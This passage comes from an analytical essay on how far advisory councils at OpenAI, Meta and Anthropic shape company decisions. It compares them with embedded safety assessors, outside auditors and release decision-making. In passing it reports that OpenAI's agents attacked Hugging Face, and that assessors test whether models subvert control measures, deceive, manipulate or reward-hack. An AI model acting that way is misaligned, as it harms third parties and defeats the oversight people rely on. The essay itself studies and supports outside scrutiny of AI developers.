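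AGMAI comes closest to the top grade. It asked labs to report how many problems their models had failed to solve, and a week later OpenAI disclosed how many it had attempted, a number that made its results look less impressive. Even this isn't conclusive evidence of AGMAI's influence, because OpenAI had mentioned a success rate in an earlier announcement.

The Meta Advisory Group and the Public Sector Council have no example at any grade.

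### Advice that leaves no trace

These examples are also a biased sample, because companies choose which advice to publicize. Suppose a council makes 20 recommendations in a year. The company was already planning six of them, adopts two it had not thought of, and declines the other 12. It can truthfully announce that eight changes reflect the council's advice. Readers see eight successes, although the council changed the company's plans only twice. A company that adopted only the six changes it had already planned could publish nearly the same announcement.

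When a council's recommendations are not public, readers may not be able to tell which ones the company refused. If AGMAI's advice had been private, readers of OpenAI's announcement would not have known that the company had refused the group's first request.

Leaks do little to correct this. The public knows about the objection to adult mode because someone told the Wall Street Journal, and reporters are more likely to hear about unanimous opposition to erotica than about a company ignoring a psychologist's memo on notification settings.

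The sample can also understate a council's influence. If an adviser persuades a product team to drop a bad idea in its first week, the company has no feature to announce and little reason to mention the advice. Outsiders cannot tell which error is larger. A company could help by publishing each year how many recommendations each council made and how many the company adopted, declined or had already planned, without disclosing their content.

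### How non-binding advice can gain force

A company can easily ignore advice if it consults the adviser late and nobody else hears of it. Advice is easier to follow before the company has finished the code or promised a date. By the time OpenAI briefed the Well-Being Council on adult mode, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been promising the feature publicly for three months. Following the members' advice would have meant reversing his promise, which was much harder than changing the wording of an alert to parents.

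Publishing a council's advice lets employees, journalists and critics compare it with what the company does, but a company may show less to advisers who publish. Companies also want notice before advice is published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but if it applied to advice on whether to launch a product, it could last until after the launch.

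A duty to reply to advice would make managers write down their reasons for declining it, and later events could prove those reasons wrong. OpenAI has shown that this is practical. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and asked outside assessors to check its methods. The assessors sent recommendations over several weeks. OpenAI changed its process, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. It responded to the Nonprofit Commission with three paragraphs of thanks, although the Commission's ten recommendations were arguably easier to answer.

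A council member's threat to resign has force if the departure would hurt the company and the member is free to explain it. Axon halted its plan for armed drones after nine members of its ethics board resigned together and published their reasons. The names of the two former Well-Being Council members disappeared from OpenAI's page without any public explanation, which did the company almost no harm. All the members at the January briefing opposed adult mode, so they could have threatened to leave as a group, but there is no sign that they did.

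Regulators and courts can attach legal consequences to a council's advice, which the council itself cannot do. An attorney general can turn a recommendation into a binding condition, and a plaintiff can use a warning to argue that a company knew of a danger. If a user were harmed through an erotic chatbot, a lawyer would likely request the record of the January briefing. No court is known to have relied on advice from any of these councils. The prospect of legal scrutiny might also make companies less candid with their advisers, or lead them to avoid putting the advice in writing.

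Legally required documents could also include commitments to consult experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's published safety framework under a California law on frontier AI and as a summary of its safety measures under a European code of practice. The risks it covers include harmful manipulation, which is close to what the Well-Being Council discusses. If the framework included a promise to consult clinicians about that risk, officials could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

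### Lending credibility

Critics say that a council gives a company credibility without limiting what it does. The Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of this over AGMAI, and Orson Aguilar made a similar complaint about the Nonprofit Commission. A company can use its advisers' names on the day it announces them, but their advice comes later and the company need not follow it. OpenAI's lawyers cited the commissioners' credentials to California's attorney general two months before the commissioners made any recommendations.

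The best argument for experts advising these companies is that the companies will decide anyway, and with less information if experts refuse to help. OpenAI was going to send alerts to the parents of suicidal teenagers. If every psychologist had declined to comment on the wording, someone with less understanding of frightened parents would have written the message, and some families would have suffered as a result. Martin Hairer defended joining AGMAI on similar grounds.

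That is a good argument for experts to advise a company, but a weaker one for letting it use their names. A company that only wants information can hire consultants, or consult clinicians whose names it seldom publishes, as OpenAI does in its Global Physician Network. A named council serves the public better than these arrangements only if journalists can question its members and the members can object openly. If their terms of appointment forbid that, the company still benefits from their reputations, but the public gains very little.

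The reply is also right only if the company would go ahead without the advisers. That is nearly always true for details of a product that people already use, but it is less certain for a product that depends on public trust, because respected advisers may make the launch possible. If OpenAI had launched adult mode in spring 2026, it could have truthfully said that it had consulted eight experts on well-being, and readers might well have taken that as the experts' approval.

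Experts can reduce the risk by bargaining before they accept a seat, when the company most wants them. They could ask for the right to publish, a written reply to their recommendations and early notice of new products. Independence alone does not solve the problem. AGMAI's members declined to join a company board, but OpenAI still cited them when it announced its results.

### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

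In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside specialists work with internal systems and records to test particular safety claims. These embedded assessors do a different job from council members. OpenAI had made the same distinction a year earlier, when it listed the Well-Being Council and the Global Physician Network as advisory groups, separate from the outside organisations that test its frontier models.

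Anthropic promised such a programme first, after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Altman followed on September 12 with a pledge that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations:

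- Apollo Research is to send six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
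- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

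The access is far more specific than anything a company has announced for a council. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will use at least one model available only inside OpenAI. They can read models' raw reasoning, many transcripts of earlier training and tests, and some of OpenAI's documents arguing that a model is safe. They may ask for more, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each participant.

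OpenAI controls some of what the assessors can publish. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish any results on internal-only models. According to Apollo's statement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

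These rules are better than those of a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI said it reviewed and approved outside testers' publications, and the sample contract it released made even its own terms confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now describe their conditions publicly, but members of the Well-Being Council are not known to have a similar right.

Transluce can also take disputes to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can go to the committee directly if that fails. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. People with the power to halt a release could therefore learn of a serious flaw in an unreleased model, even though the public would not hear of it from Transluce.

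Goodfire is the least like an independent examiner. Mowshowitz thought its assignment looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

OpenAI's protocols for the assessments include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which presumably restrict moves between an assessor and the company. Nobody has announced similar rules for the councils at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, although each company has had an adviser join its staff.

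Critics nonetheless objected that the access fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees may know about failures that nobody recorded in a test report. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage employees from sharing bad news.

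OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, but it expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Apollo has since complained about its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to draw conclusions about OpenAI's models in general. But outsiders learned of the dispute within three weeks of the announcement, whereas the Well-Being Council's objection took about two months to become public, and did so only through a newspaper.

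### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of misbehaving AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

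In its main assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and let METR question its researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

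Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times the earlier one.

In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same document, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR also calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. An adviser who received only the published report could not have known that the private one was less certain.

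METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models had been low in mid-July, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, and METR's review may have had nothing to do with it. Still, Anthropic changed its position on a central safety question soon after outside criticism, and no advisory council can point to a similar dated change.

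METR could not publish much of its reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as a way to protect Anthropic's commercial interests and avoid giving rivals a shortcut. The concern about rivals is reasonable, since a safety report that helped competitors speed up would partly defeat its own purpose. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

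METR's terms had improved quickly, however. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review of the same August report, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not use that right and removed nothing. By November, METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether the redaction mattered to the conclusions.

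### Outside auditors by the end of December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The White House named the six companies on December 3, Reuters reported. The promise follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before those standards are set.

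Anthropic described the Accord as allowing companies to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". An evaluator such as Transluce might test whether a model deceives people, while an auditor might check only whether the company followed its own procedures. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling the Accord, and thought this plausible. It is not yet clear whether the auditors will publish their findings.

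An auditor must deliver a finding, and the Nonprofit Commission is the only company council known to have the same obligation. Auditors may also make councils look less useful if the public comes to expect outside scrutiny in the form of tests and records, though they will not replace a psychologist who can advise on what to tell a parent.

### Who decides whether to release a model

No council described here is known to decide whether a company releases a frontier model. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make that decision and directors supervise them. Meta's advisers had no vote, and AGMAI has no vote at any lab.

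Clinicians come closest to having an indirect role in product and safety decisions, because their work led OpenAI to add emotional reliance to its safety tests for new models. A bad score could presumably delay a model, but OpenAI would decide which scores justified a delay.

The embedded assessors have no announced power to stop a release either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carried little weight in decisions. Their advantage over the councils is that at least one of them, Transluce, can take a concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. There is no sign that Well-Being Council members could have taken their objection to adult mode to the committee, or that anyone at OpenAI passed it on.
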